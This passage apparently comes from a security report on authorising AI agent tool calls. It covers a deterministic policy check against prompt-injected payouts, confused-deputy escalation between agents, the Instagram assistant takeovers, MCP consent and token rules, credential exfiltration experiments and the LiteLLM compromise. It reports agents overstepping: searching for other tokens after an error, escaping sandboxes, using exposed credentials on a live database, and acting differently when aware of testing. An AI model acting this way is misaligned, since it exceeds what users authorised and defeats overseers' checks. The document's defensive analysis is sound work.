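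| Check, in order | Condition for passing | Payout to `acct_ATTACKER_999` |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists this tool | Passes |
| Allowed values | Every restricted argument has a value from its permitted set | Fails, so ScopeGate denies the call |
| Money ceiling | For payments and refunds, the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling | Not reached |
| Idempotency | If the policy requires a key against repeated actions, the trusted context contains one | Not reached |
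| Default deny | The call has passed every check without an error | Not reached |

The account number is well formed but isn't in the verified set, so the tool never runs. In the LangChain test, the normal route had carried out this same call.

The later checks matter more for refunds. If the policy sets a ceiling of $200, ScopeGate denies a $5,000 refund even when the customer is genuine. Payment services often identify each request with an idempotency key, so that repeating the request doesn't trigger a second payment. ScopeGate requires this key to come from the application's trusted context, which limits the damage if an agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps sending the same refund.

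If the policy lists only one verified account, the agent cannot change where the income goes. If the merchant switches banks, someone has to add the new account to the policy before the agent can use it. This is a small inconvenience, since the change happens only every few years, and it keeps the decision away from an agent that reads messages from strangers.

Refunds are harder to cover with a fixed list, because the right customer and amount depend on the order. An operator could take the permitted values from its order records, but would then have to maintain that connection and protect the records. A ceiling on the amount is simpler but less precise, since it can block a very large refund but not a small one that the shop doesn't owe. Even a good policy therefore only approximates what the principal authorised.

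### Why the model must not supply the policy

ScopeGate works only if the text that misleads the model cannot also change the policy. A planted message can lead the model to replace the merchant's account with another one, but it cannot add that account to the verified set. If the harness instead took the list of acceptable accounts for the current task from the model, the same message could corrupt both the call and the list used to check it.

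Mellafe Zuvic applies this requirement to every stage of preparing a policy. No part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, whether someone writes it in advance, loads it at the start of a session or refreshes it later. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation. The rule is strict enough that a developer breaks it by asking a coding agent to draft the list of verified accounts, even if the payment agent can't reach the finished file.

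A policy of this kind doesn't depend on why the model proposed a bad call. Someone might have planted text in an email, or tampered with the model during training so that a certain phrase triggers the action. Tampering during training is very hard to detect, but ScopeGate would still deny the resulting payout call. ScopeGate does not stop false or harmful text that the model sends to the user without calling a tool.

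Operators can place ScopeGate inside the application, in a separate program beside it, or at a central gateway that all calls pass through. Mellafe Zuvic tested only the first arrangement. In all three, every consequential call has to go through the check, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

### How well ScopeGate has been tested

Mellafe Zuvic first tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed cases designed to get an unauthorised call past its checks, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. The suite had already exposed an error in an earlier prototype, which let through the special value "not a number" when it compared the amount with the ceiling. The repaired version requires a finite number within the range. Because the result of 0 in 48 comes from the repaired program, it is closer to a check that known problems stay fixed than to a fresh trial.

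In a second test, GLM-5.2 played an attacker that could read the reason for each denial and adjust its next attempt. Of its 40 attempts, nine were malformed, two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed, and 29 were unauthorised calls that ScopeGate denied. In a mock payment service, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air each attempted an unauthorised payout in 10 of 10 trials, and ScopeGate denied all 20.

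ScopeGate is deterministic, so if it denies a call once, it will deny that call again under the same policy. Success rates are therefore less informative for ScopeGate than for a model. The more important questions are whether the code has errors that nobody has tried to trigger and whether operators write complete policies. One person wrote the program, the fixed cases and the policy in these tests, and the payments were not real. Mellafe Zuvic himself asks for wider testing by others and for longer attacks.

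The evidence that ScopeGate does not block legitimate work is weaker. It denied none of 10 benign calls, five from each of two models. Even in a random sample of 10 ordinary business calls, a true denial rate of 26% would produce no denials about one time in twenty. The calls tested were simple ones in a prepared scenario, whereas a real shop has unusual refunds, new suppliers and customers who change their minds. An operator who finds that the policy blocks such work may well loosen it, and no test has measured how secure the loosened policy would be.

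### Who should write the rules

The companies behind these frameworks leave authorisation to the developers who build applications on them. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to limit permissions to what the application needs and to assume that a model may use a credential in any way the credential permits, such as deleting data if a database password allows it. Microsoft likewise calls the security of agents built with its Agent Framework a shared responsibility, in which developers validate inputs and configure tools.

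This arrangement makes sense because LangChain's staff cannot know which bank accounts belong to a shop or how large its refunds normally are. The integrator can find out, and can decide how much inconvenience the business will accept. OpenAI offers developers automatic checks on a tool's arguments and pauses for human approval, and lets them choose where to use each. In Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement*, an example built with Portia AI's software always pauses the agent before it creates a refund. A person then gives final approval with the help of a model's assessment.

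But a framework could leave the rules to the integrator and still refuse to run any tool that moves money or deletes data until the developer had supplied a policy for it. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include this idea, under which a system denies access unless a rule grants it. A developer who forgot the policy would notice at once, because the agent couldn't pay anyone. Under the present defaults, the agent works without a policy, so demonstrations don't reveal that it is missing.

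A stricter default would break existing applications, and developers in a hurry might write a rule that allows everything. LangChain's advice about credentials is sound, and it may be enough for a tool that only reads data. It is much less helpful when an agent's job requires a powerful action, because the credential then has to permit that action, and a proper use differs from an improper one only in the values in the call.

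### Changes since June 2026

LangChain has since added more controls, but developers still have to turn them on. Version 1.4.6, which followed the 1 September release of version 1.4.0 (LangChain's *Changelog*, 2026), added an option to pause separately for each call that needs human review. By default, LangChain still groups the calls from one model turn, and it will do so until at least the next major release. The new option changes how reviewers answer, but developers still decide which calls reviewers see.

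According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, developers have to add the review component to an agent and list the tools it covers. They can also write a condition that examines a call's arguments, such as one that pauses the call only when a payout account is outside a verified set. This is similar to ScopeGate's check on values, except that a call with an unverified account goes to a person for review instead of being denied. LangChain also runs unlisted tools without review, which is the opposite of ScopeGate's default.

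Version 1.5.0 introduced a trial feature called auto mode. According to LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware*, a separate model estimates the probability that a call is risky or that the user did not authorise it, and the harness blocks the call if the estimate is 0.5 or higher. Auto mode also covers only the tools that a developer lists. It checks individual calls, but relies on a model's judgement, so it isn't the deterministic check that Mellafe Zuvic was looking for.

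LlamaIndex released version 0.14.24, the successor to the version in the audit, on 19 August. LlamaIndex's *ChangeLog* (2026) lists no authorisation check on tool calls among the changes. In LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop*, the developer of a dangerous tool writes the confirmation request into the tool itself, as in June.

Stripe's remote server, which the audit did not cover, has some firmer controls. As of November 2026, Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* marked refunds and several kinds of money transfer as requiring human confirmation. Stripe also announced that from December the server would reject full-access secret keys and restricted keys not created for agents. Agents would then have to connect through a user's authorised session, which lasts at most 14 days, or with a key made for agents. Stripe still advises users to turn on tool approval in their own software so they can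 review each call before it runs.

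## How does authority get lost or enlarged when agents work for several parties?

To check a tool call properly, software has to establish whose authority the call uses. This is easy when one person runs one agent with their own credentials, but harder when many people share an agent or agents pass work to each other, because each handover can lose the record of who asked for what. The next agent or service then uses its own permissions, which may be broader than the requester's.

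### One agent with many users

Companies often give a shared agent a service account, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person. Employees log in to the agent under their own names, but the agent logs in to the company's databases under its service account. The salary request described earlier succeeds because the query reaches the HR database without the employee's name, so the database can apply only the agent's wider rights.

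The agent can instead pass the user's identity with each request, so the service holding the data can check both parties' rights, as the definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* requires. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and consider this arrangement the closest to complete mediation. Agents, login systems and data services must agree on how to describe the user, though many of them belong to different companies.

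A software company that serves many businesses from one system has a similar problem. Each business is a tenant, and no tenant should be able to read another's data. In an ordinary application, a request includes the tenant's identifier, and the service validates it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that this check is not enough when a language model writes the request, because the model may have read text from an outsider and can supply the wrong tenant's identifier. That identifier is valid, so it passes the check, and the service returns another company's records.

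*The Stochastic Deputy* argues that a model cannot be relied on to work out whose authority it is using. But the harness has the login record, so it can fill in the tenant's identifier itself and ignore anything the model writes there. The *Security Best Practices* for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) similarly recommend that a server file each stored item, such as a shopping cart, under the user ID from the verified login and reject requests for it from anyone else, even someone who has the right cart number.

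The smart home that Ji and colleagues studied also has a shared agent, which controls the house for owners and guests. Guests may leave messages, but only owners may open the front door. When an owner asks the agent to read the messages, a guest's text enters the same context as the owner's request, and the agent can end up opening the door for the guest. Ji and colleagues produced this result in systems with defences against prompt injection, and concluded that agents need to keep different users' contexts apart.

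Separation is difficult here because the owner wants the agent to read the guest's message. But the harness can record that the text came from a guest and block it from triggering the owner's tools.

### The Instagram takeovers

Checking the user's permissions as well as the agent's does not work for every service, because some services exist to do things that users cannot do alone. For example, someone locked out of an account cannot log in to prove they own it. An assistant that helps them has to use its own authority, so its safety depends on what evidence of ownership it requires first.

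In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, it would be able to reset passwords and do other important account maintenance. On 31 May Meta discovered that outsiders had used an assistant of this kind to take over other people's Instagram accounts.

According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the assistant could trigger an email with a password reset link, but the software behind it did not properly check that the email address belonged to the account. People who asked for help with someone else's account therefore received links that let them set a new password. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond the password.

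Meta reported 20,225 affected people in total, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The notice dates the breach to 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it. Meta told Nebraska in a letter that the state's figure was an upper bound, since some of the people who used the links may have been the real owners. The total is presumably an upper bound too.

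Meta wrote that the assistant "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* puts more emphasis on the chatbot, reporting that hackers asked it to link their own email address to the account they wanted. Both descriptions can be true. The assistant passed on an address that a stranger had chosen, as the compiler at Tymshare passed on a file name, and the code behind it did not check whether the stranger was entitled to choose it.

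The attack worked without any instructions hidden in a document. A more cautious model might have stopped some of the hackers, but comparing the address with the one on file would have been far more reliable. Meta disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users verify their identity again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the assistant.

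### One agent asks another

Developers often divide work among several agents, each with its own tools. Because the agents exchange messages, one can ask another to do something that it cannot do itself. The division therefore may not enforce least privilege as well as it seems to. An agent that searches the web has no need to control the locks, for example, but it could ask the agent that controls them to open one.

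Ji and colleagues demonstrated this in another smart-home system. A user installs a search agent from an outside developer alongside an existing agent that controls the locks. The search agent has no tool for unlocking doors, but when it messages the lock agent asking for the front door to be unlocked, the lock agent complies. A dishonest developer can prompt the request through the search agent's instructions, or a web page can mislead a search agent built by an honest developer into sending it.

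Android phones had this problem before AI agents did. Ji and colleagues describe an app that lacks permission to use the phone's location but gets the location through the system's settings app. Two apps can also combine their permissions. If one can read a password and the other can use the internet, together they can send the password to a stranger, which neither could do alone.

Agents are more exposed than apps because they accept requests in ordinary language. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. A model tends to treat a message from another agent as a legitimate instruction, as it would a message from its user.

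Ji and colleagues reproduced the problem in three multi-agent systems and concluded that it is pervasive. Their demonstrations show that it doesn't depend on one product's design, but as proofs of concept, they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

Checking each agent's permissions would not have kept the door shut, because the search agent was allowed to send the message and the lock agent was allowed to unlock the door. The lock agent could refuse requests from any agent that lacks the unlocking tool. This would have worked here, but it would also block legitimate requests. For example, an owner might ask the search agent to find a plumber and arrange for the lock agent to let the plumber in. That request should succeed because the owner has the right to open the door, even though the search agent doesn't. The lock agent needs proof that the owner made the request, and an ordinary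 message between agents doesn't provide it.

### From a main agent to a sub-agent

Coding agents often split a large job by starting sub-agents, which are copies of a model with their own contexts. The main agent writes an instruction for each sub-agent, and the harness puts it where a user's request would normally go, so the sub-agent receives the instruction as though the user had written it.

Suppose a user asks why a website is slow. The main agent decides that an old database is the cause and tells a sub-agent to delete it. The main agent's context shows that the user asked only for an explanation, but in the sub-agent's context the instruction to delete the database appears as the user's message, and nothing indicates that the user never asked for it. An automated reviewer that reads only the sub-agent's context would conclude that the user had authorised the deletion.

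Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how the company responded to this problem. In auto mode, an automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to decide whether the user authorised an action. Anthropic added a review when the main agent delegates a task, while the reviewer can still compare the task with what the user wrote. If the user did not authorise the task, the reviewer can stop the sub-agent from starting.

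A sub-agent can also begin with a proper task and go wrong later, for example by reading a web page that contains a prompt injection. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer examine each sub-agent's full history of actions once the sub-agent finishes. If the reviewer finds a problem, the harness adds a security warning to the results before the main agent reads them.

The review on return cannot undo what the sub-agent has already done. It gives the main agent a reason to distrust the results, but the main agent still receives them and has to decide how to use them. The reviewer also checks the sub-agent's individual actions as they happen, but those checks rely on the sub-agent's context, where the original instruction already appears to come from the user.

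*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that handovers in coding-agent harnesses can make text from an untrusted source look like an instruction from the user. This happens because the harness relabels the text without recording where it came from. A harness that kept this record could show the sub-agent and the reviewer that the main agent wrote the instruction, and which outside documents it had read beforehand. This is the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues recommended for ordinary programs.

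### Consent and tokens in the Model Context Protocol

Authority also passes between companies, and much of it now goes through MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client connects an agent to them. Some servers are proxies, which pass requests on to another company's service, such as an online calendar.

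Users usually grant this kind of access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without receiving the password. The calendar company shows the user a consent screen with the name of the program requesting access. If the user agrees, the company issues a token, a piece of data that the program attaches to later requests as proof of permission.

A proxy can make a user's consent cover more than the user intended. The proxy may use a single registration with the calendar company for all its clients. When a user first approves access, the calendar company may store a cookie in the user's browser to skip the consent screen next time. If a different client later requests access through the same proxy, the calendar company recognises the proxy's registration, finds the cookie and doesn't ask again. The second client, which may be an attacker's, then gets access that the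 user approved only for the first.

Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of remembered checks applies here. The cookie correctly records that the user approved the proxy, but the proxy now serves a client the user has never heard of. The calendar company cannot fix this alone, because the proxy uses the same registration for both clients.

MCP's rules therefore require the proxy to ask the user about each client before it sends the user on to the other company. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July release, also forbids token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token without checking its audience (the service it is meant for) and forwards it unchanged to another service. That second service may treat the token as if the server had checked it, and its logs may show the request as coming from the wrong party. The table combines that document's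 requirements with those in *Security Best Practices*.

| Step | What the specification and its security guidance require |
|---|---|
| A client asks a proxy for access | The proxy checks whether this user has approved this client |
| The proxy asks for consent | The page names the client, lists the permissions it wants and shows where the tokens will go |
| The user agrees | The proxy records the approval for that client only |
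| A client presents a token | The server rejects any token that was not issued for that server |
| The server calls another service | The server uses a separate token from that service's authorisation system |

The July release also discourages automatically registering new clients, which is one of the conditions for the proxy problem. Proxies that still support automatic registration remain exposed unless they ask for consent properly. According to the changelog in Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must also check the issuer named in an authorisation response before exchanging that response for a token. This helps stop an attacker who runs one authorisation system from obtaining codes issued by another.

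These rules protect users only where developers follow them. The previous release, Model Context Protocol (2025), made support for authorisation optional. Some servers communicate through a program's standard input and output, and these typically run on the user's own computer. The release directed them to take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings they inherit when they start. Such a server may have considerable ambient authority without any consent screen.

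Even a proxy that follows every rule verifies only that the user allowed a particular client to use the calendar. If the agent behind that client then cancels all of next week's meetings, the consent and the token will both be valid.

### When every identity is correct

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests how much a service can learn about a request that has passed through several agents. The test uses a synthetic medical claim and synthetic patient data. A patient's agent sends the claim to a hospital's agent, which validates it and passes it to an insurer's agent. The insurer's agent checks a digital signature that identifies the hospital's agent as the sender. It separately checks a record of what the patient's side authorised, including the treatment and the maximum amount.

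The checks rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering. The exception came from a test of one component in isolation, in which the patient's agent appeared to give the hospital's agent an additional right to approve reimbursements. The component confirmed that the expected parties had handled the claim in the expected order, but did not compare what each of them was allowed to do. If *Scope_i* is the authority at one step, safe delegation requires that

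*Scope_{i+1}* ⊆ *Scope_i*,

so that nobody can pass on more authority than they received. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes a similar gap in OAuth's system for exchanging tokens, which can record a chain of parties but does not itself narrow the authority at each step.

In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent dishonestly raised the maximum amount from €120 to €9,000, and the claim passed every check, including those in the insurer's application. The identities were all correct, but the parties shared the secret key that protected the authorisation record, so the hospital's agent could produce a valid record for the new amount. A valid record proved only that someone with the key had made it, not that the patient's side had set the amount.

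Donno and colleagues suggest preserving the original party's signature along the whole chain, or using tokens that intermediaries can restrict but not extend. Either would have exposed the change to €9,000, but both make keys and credentials harder to manage. Speed is less of a problem, since all the checks in the prototype together took a median of about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time.

But a signature from the patient's side would not prove that the patient wanted the claim, because in this prototype the patient's agent writes the authorisation. If that agent were a language model, it might misunderstand the patient or be misled by a document, and sign the wrong claim. The hospital and the insurer would correctly verify that the claim came from the patient's agent and that nobody had altered it. *Delegation Without Trust* would require every agent's authority to be traceable to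 a human grant. That would help investigators and rule out some forgeries, but the grant is often a short request that an agent has to interpret.

Surapani and colleagues describe actions of this kind as "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization". In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user gave it only permission to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the caller but has no information about the user's request or the message that led to the payment.

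More detailed tokens would help. An OAuth permission such as `files.read` lets a program read files but doesn't specify which documents the task needs, who may receive their contents or what the user wants done with them. Newer OAuth extensions can describe a single transaction in more detail, but someone or something still has to translate the user's request into those details. When an agent does this, anything it misunderstands becomes part of the authorisation.

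Permission for each step also does not imply permission for the result. An assistant may have proper access to a person's calendar, location, email and contacts. It could combine them to infer a relationship that none of them reveals on its own and that the person never meant to disclose. This could happen even if each service checked the right identity and answered only permitted requests.

Authority can also become outdated during a task. Surapani and colleagues note that a call may be valid as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent supervising them, and argues that a change in permissions has to interrupt work in progress. If a user changes their mind ten minutes into a task, a one-hour token issued at the start will still be valid for another fifty minutes.

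## How do credentials leak through an agent's context?

Many services accept a token or key from anyone who presents it. If such a credential enters an agent's context, the model can copy it into anything it writes or use it for a purpose its owner didn't intend.

### Why a secret is hard to contain

Secrets enter the context during ordinary work, such as when a user pastes a key into a request or an agent repairing a program opens the settings file that holds the program's database password. The harness then usually includes the secret in the text it gives the model at every later step. This risk is easy to overlook when the agent reads a file, because reading changes nothing on the computer.

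The model can repeat the secret in several places. If it puts the secret in a tool argument, whoever runs the tool receives it. If the argument is a web address, the website can record the whole address, secret included. Many harnesses log tool calls for debugging, and far more people may have access to the logs than to the secret itself. Some agents also write notes to a memory file, which can carry the secret into a later, unrelated task. And if the model includes the secret in a message to another agent, the secret enters that agent's context and can leak from there in the same ways.

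Once a credential has been copied to several places, deleting one copy achieves little, so the usual remedy is to revoke it and issue a new one.

Two failures can follow. The secret can leave the system, allowing an outsider to use it. Or the agent can use a credential issued for another task, even if the secret never leaves the machine.

### Secrets that leave the system

In *Silent Egress*, Lan and colleagues at eBay measured the first failure. Egress is traffic that leaves a network. The researchers built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model that they ran locally. Whenever the user mentioned a web page, the harness automatically fetched it and added its title, description and text to the context. The context also contained a secret, such as an API key, and the agent had a tool for making web requests. The user always asked for a summary of the page. The researchers planted an instruction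 in the page and set up a server to record whatever the agent sent.

The experiment varied where in the page the instruction appeared, how the agent reached the page and how the instruction asked for the data. This gave 16 configurations with 30 runs each. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). Not all of these requests carried the secret, but when the instruction asked for the whole secret in one request, the agent leaked it in 96.7% of runs. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

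In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply gave no sign of the leak. The user would have received a normal summary, and a safety check that examined only replies would have missed the leak.

Lan and colleagues then tested defences against one of the configurations, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
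| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction not to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and labels together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted web domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words associated with secrets | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The instruction not to obey web content helped somewhat, but the labels alone had no effect. Using both prevented the leak in three more runs out of 30 than the instruction alone, which could easily be chance. With the list of permitted domains, the agent tried to send the data in every run, and the software blocked each attempt. The software checks the domain when the tool runs, so this works even if the planted text has completely misled the model.

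The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. These filters act after the model has written its request, so they should not affect how often it tries. Yet attempts fell to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids sending random-looking data while the filter is active, but they do not explain how it would detect the filter. The second filter had nothing to block, so its perfect score is not evidence that it works.

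Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by placing the secret in plain view and giving the model only minimal instructions, so the 88.1% is not an estimate for agents in general. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. In Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark, however, flagship models failed much less often on average than low-cost ones, which suggests otherwise. The difference between defences that try to persuade the model and those that block the destination is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it follows from where each defence acts.

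### Agents that use credentials they find

Agents also mishandle credentials when no attacker is involved. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal compute cluster. The token stayed inside the company, but anyone able to read it on the cluster could have used it to act under the engineer's name, within the token's permissions.

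In another case, an agent received an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens instead of asking the user for help. Anthropic's automated reviewer now blocks such searches because the tokens may belong to a different task.

The agent could read the files, and a token it found might well have worked, but nobody had authorised it to use one. The error may even have marked a limit that somebody set on purpose. Miller and colleagues warned about programs that try every key until one opens the door, and an agent that collects tokens after a refusal is close to doing that. The service receiving the token cannot detect the problem, because a token does not usually show which task its owner meant it for.

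Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness. The agent understands the user's goal and tries to reach it, but takes steps the user would not have approved. Such steps are hard to distinguish from ordinary problem-solving, and some use of stored credentials is legitimate. For example, the reviewer's rules make an exception for standard ways of logging in.

Anthropic has also built a test of whether agents go beyond their assigned environment. Claude models get routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses, and something outside each sandbox would help them finish the task (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models.

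Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives figures from what appears to be the same test. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. The percentages for the two newer models are probably lower than a fifth because they only count cases where a model used what it could reach, and a model can discover that it has access to a file without using it.

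The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower. But a model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall from 39% would carry over to real work.

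Some of this behaviour has occurred outside the laboratory's control. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, and the company rated the incident as low severity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which a misconfigured test gave Claude models internet access while their instructions described a simulation. In one of them, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Mythos 5 used a security company's exposed credentials to explore the company's live database.

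Simple measures seem to help a lot. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. Such measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. This fits the earlier finding that Claude Code rarely overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had consented to. Instructions helped much less with Lan and colleagues' agent, though it used a far weaker model and was also reading text written to mislead it.

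### The LiteLLM compromise

Both failures do more damage when many credentials are in one place. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that receives an application's requests for a language model and forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider with the right key. A company that uses it may therefore keep the keys for all these services together. LiteLLM had 95 million downloads in one month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026).

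On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. They contained code that searched a computer for cloud credentials, database passwords, remote-login keys and other secrets, and sent what it found to a domain LiteLLM did not own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by the team that first reported the problem to PyPI, also describes a release that stole credentials, and adds that the code could spread through Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines on which many companies run their software.

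A few days later, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explained the cause in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). They said the system that tested and published new versions ran every step in one shared environment, where long-lived publishing credentials were available as environment variables. One step ran Trivy, a security scanner, without pinning it to a specific version. As far as the company could tell, a compromised version of Trivy read the credentials, and the attackers used them to upload their own releases. OSV's *MAL 2026 2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also identifies the Trivy scan as the attackers' way in.

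The scanner needed to read LiteLLM's code, not publish it, so the shared environment violated the principle of least privilege, as Tymshare's license had. LiteLLM responded by planning separate environments for tests, security scans and publishing. It also began replacing the long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones.

The users' losses depended on what else was on their machines. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the altered versions to treat every credential on the affected system as compromised and replace it. Some users had LiteLLM only because another program, such as an agent framework, had installed it. Customers who ran the company's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, were safe because the image pinned its components to specific versions.

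In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS, instead writes that the attack succeeded because LiteLLM concentrated long-lived credentials in one place. He gives an estimate of 500,000 affected corporate identities. LiteLLM's own account suggests that the concentration of credentials in the build system let a compromised scanner obtain the right to publish, while their concentration on users' machines determined how much the thieves could take but was not how they got in. No agent was misled, and the malicious code would have worked equally well without a language model.

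### Brokers that hold the credential

A credential broker is software, separate from the model, that holds the key and attaches it to the model's requests. The key stays out of the context, so it cannot reach a log or a memory file through the model's output.

This protection does not stop an agent from misusing the key. The shop assistant described earlier had a simple form of it, since the payment tool attached the merchant's key, but a planted message could still lead the assistant to redirect the shop's income.

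Hartman proposes a more elaborate design, the Credential Broker for Agents, in an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. One part of the broker decides whether to grant a request but has no access to the credentials. The other issues credentials, but only with a signed approval from the first. The agent never receives a long-lived credential, only a temporary token tied to its own cryptographic identity, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it elsewhere.

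Hartman's example is an agent that looks after a company's cloud systems. It reads performance metrics, queries a database, creates a ticket if something looks wrong and notifies the staff on call. Without a broker, the agent holds long-lived credentials for all four services from the start. With a broker, it requests access to the metrics and receives a token that only permits reading them and expires after 60 seconds. It must make another request to query the database. Low-risk requests are approved automatically, while riskier ones need a person's approval. The broker also plants decoy credentials, and if anyone tries to use one, it cancels all the agent's credentials.

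According to Hartman, an attacker who takes control of the agent while it is reading the metrics cannot move on to the database, because the database credential does not exist yet. This is true of an attacker who only has a copy of the token, but a misled agent can request database access from the broker itself. The broker may well grant it, since querying the database is part of the agent's normal work. The broker also relies on the agent's description of what it needs. Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no policy may come from a model's output addresses a closely related weakness. A broker can therefore limit an agent to the services and permissions its job requires, but it needs another way to check whether the principal wanted a particular action within those limits.

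The broker also concentrates many credentials in one place, as LiteLLM did. Hartman's division into two parts is meant to reduce this risk. An attacker who controlled only the deciding part would find no credentials there, although they could presumably approve requests for new tokens. The article gives a worked example but reports no tests, so it is too early to know how well the broker would work or how much it would slow agents down.

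### Short-lived tokens and outbound limits

Short-lived tokens help even without a full broker. A token that expires after a minute is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day, or to an agent that comes across it in an old configuration file during another task. If LiteLLM's build system had held only temporary publishing credentials, the attackers would have had much less time to use them.

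Software can make many requests with a token that expires in a minute, and deleting a database may take only one, so a token's scope matters at least as much as its lifetime. A narrow scope is hard to choose in advance because an agent's needs change as it works. If the scope is too narrow, the agent will run into authentication errors, which led Anthropic's agent to search for other tokens. A company that adopts short-lived tokens also has to remove the old long-lived ones, or the agent may find and use them.

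Outbound limits act when data is about to leave. The list of permitted domains in Lan and colleagues' experiment stopped every attempt, but the attacker's server was not on the list. They acknowledge that such lists are harder to run in practice. An agent that does research on the open web needs to visit sites that nobody can list beforehand. A permitted site can also be the wrong place for particular data. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent tried to share a script through a GitHub page to debug it. Many coding agents need access to GitHub, but the user might have considered the script confidential.

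Outbound limits also don't prevent an agent that finds a credential from using it inside the company's own network. For example, the agent could take a colleague's token and change an internal database without sending any data out.

Lan and colleagues also suggest provenance tracking, so that the harness can block a request, or ask the user to approve it, if text from a web page affected its address or contents. They did not test this, and they point out that asking the user is a weak safeguard because a request to send data can look like a routine connection check, and most users have no way to tell the difference.

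## Do people catch the dangerous action when asked to approve it?

Asking the user to approve actions is the most familiar safeguard against an agent that oversteps. Lan and colleagues considered it weak against data leaks, and experiments published in 2026 suggest that it is weak against other dangerous actions too. People approve many actions they should refuse, even when the approval prompt is accurate, and a misled agent can describe the action misleadingly.

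### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research company recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands when prompted. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

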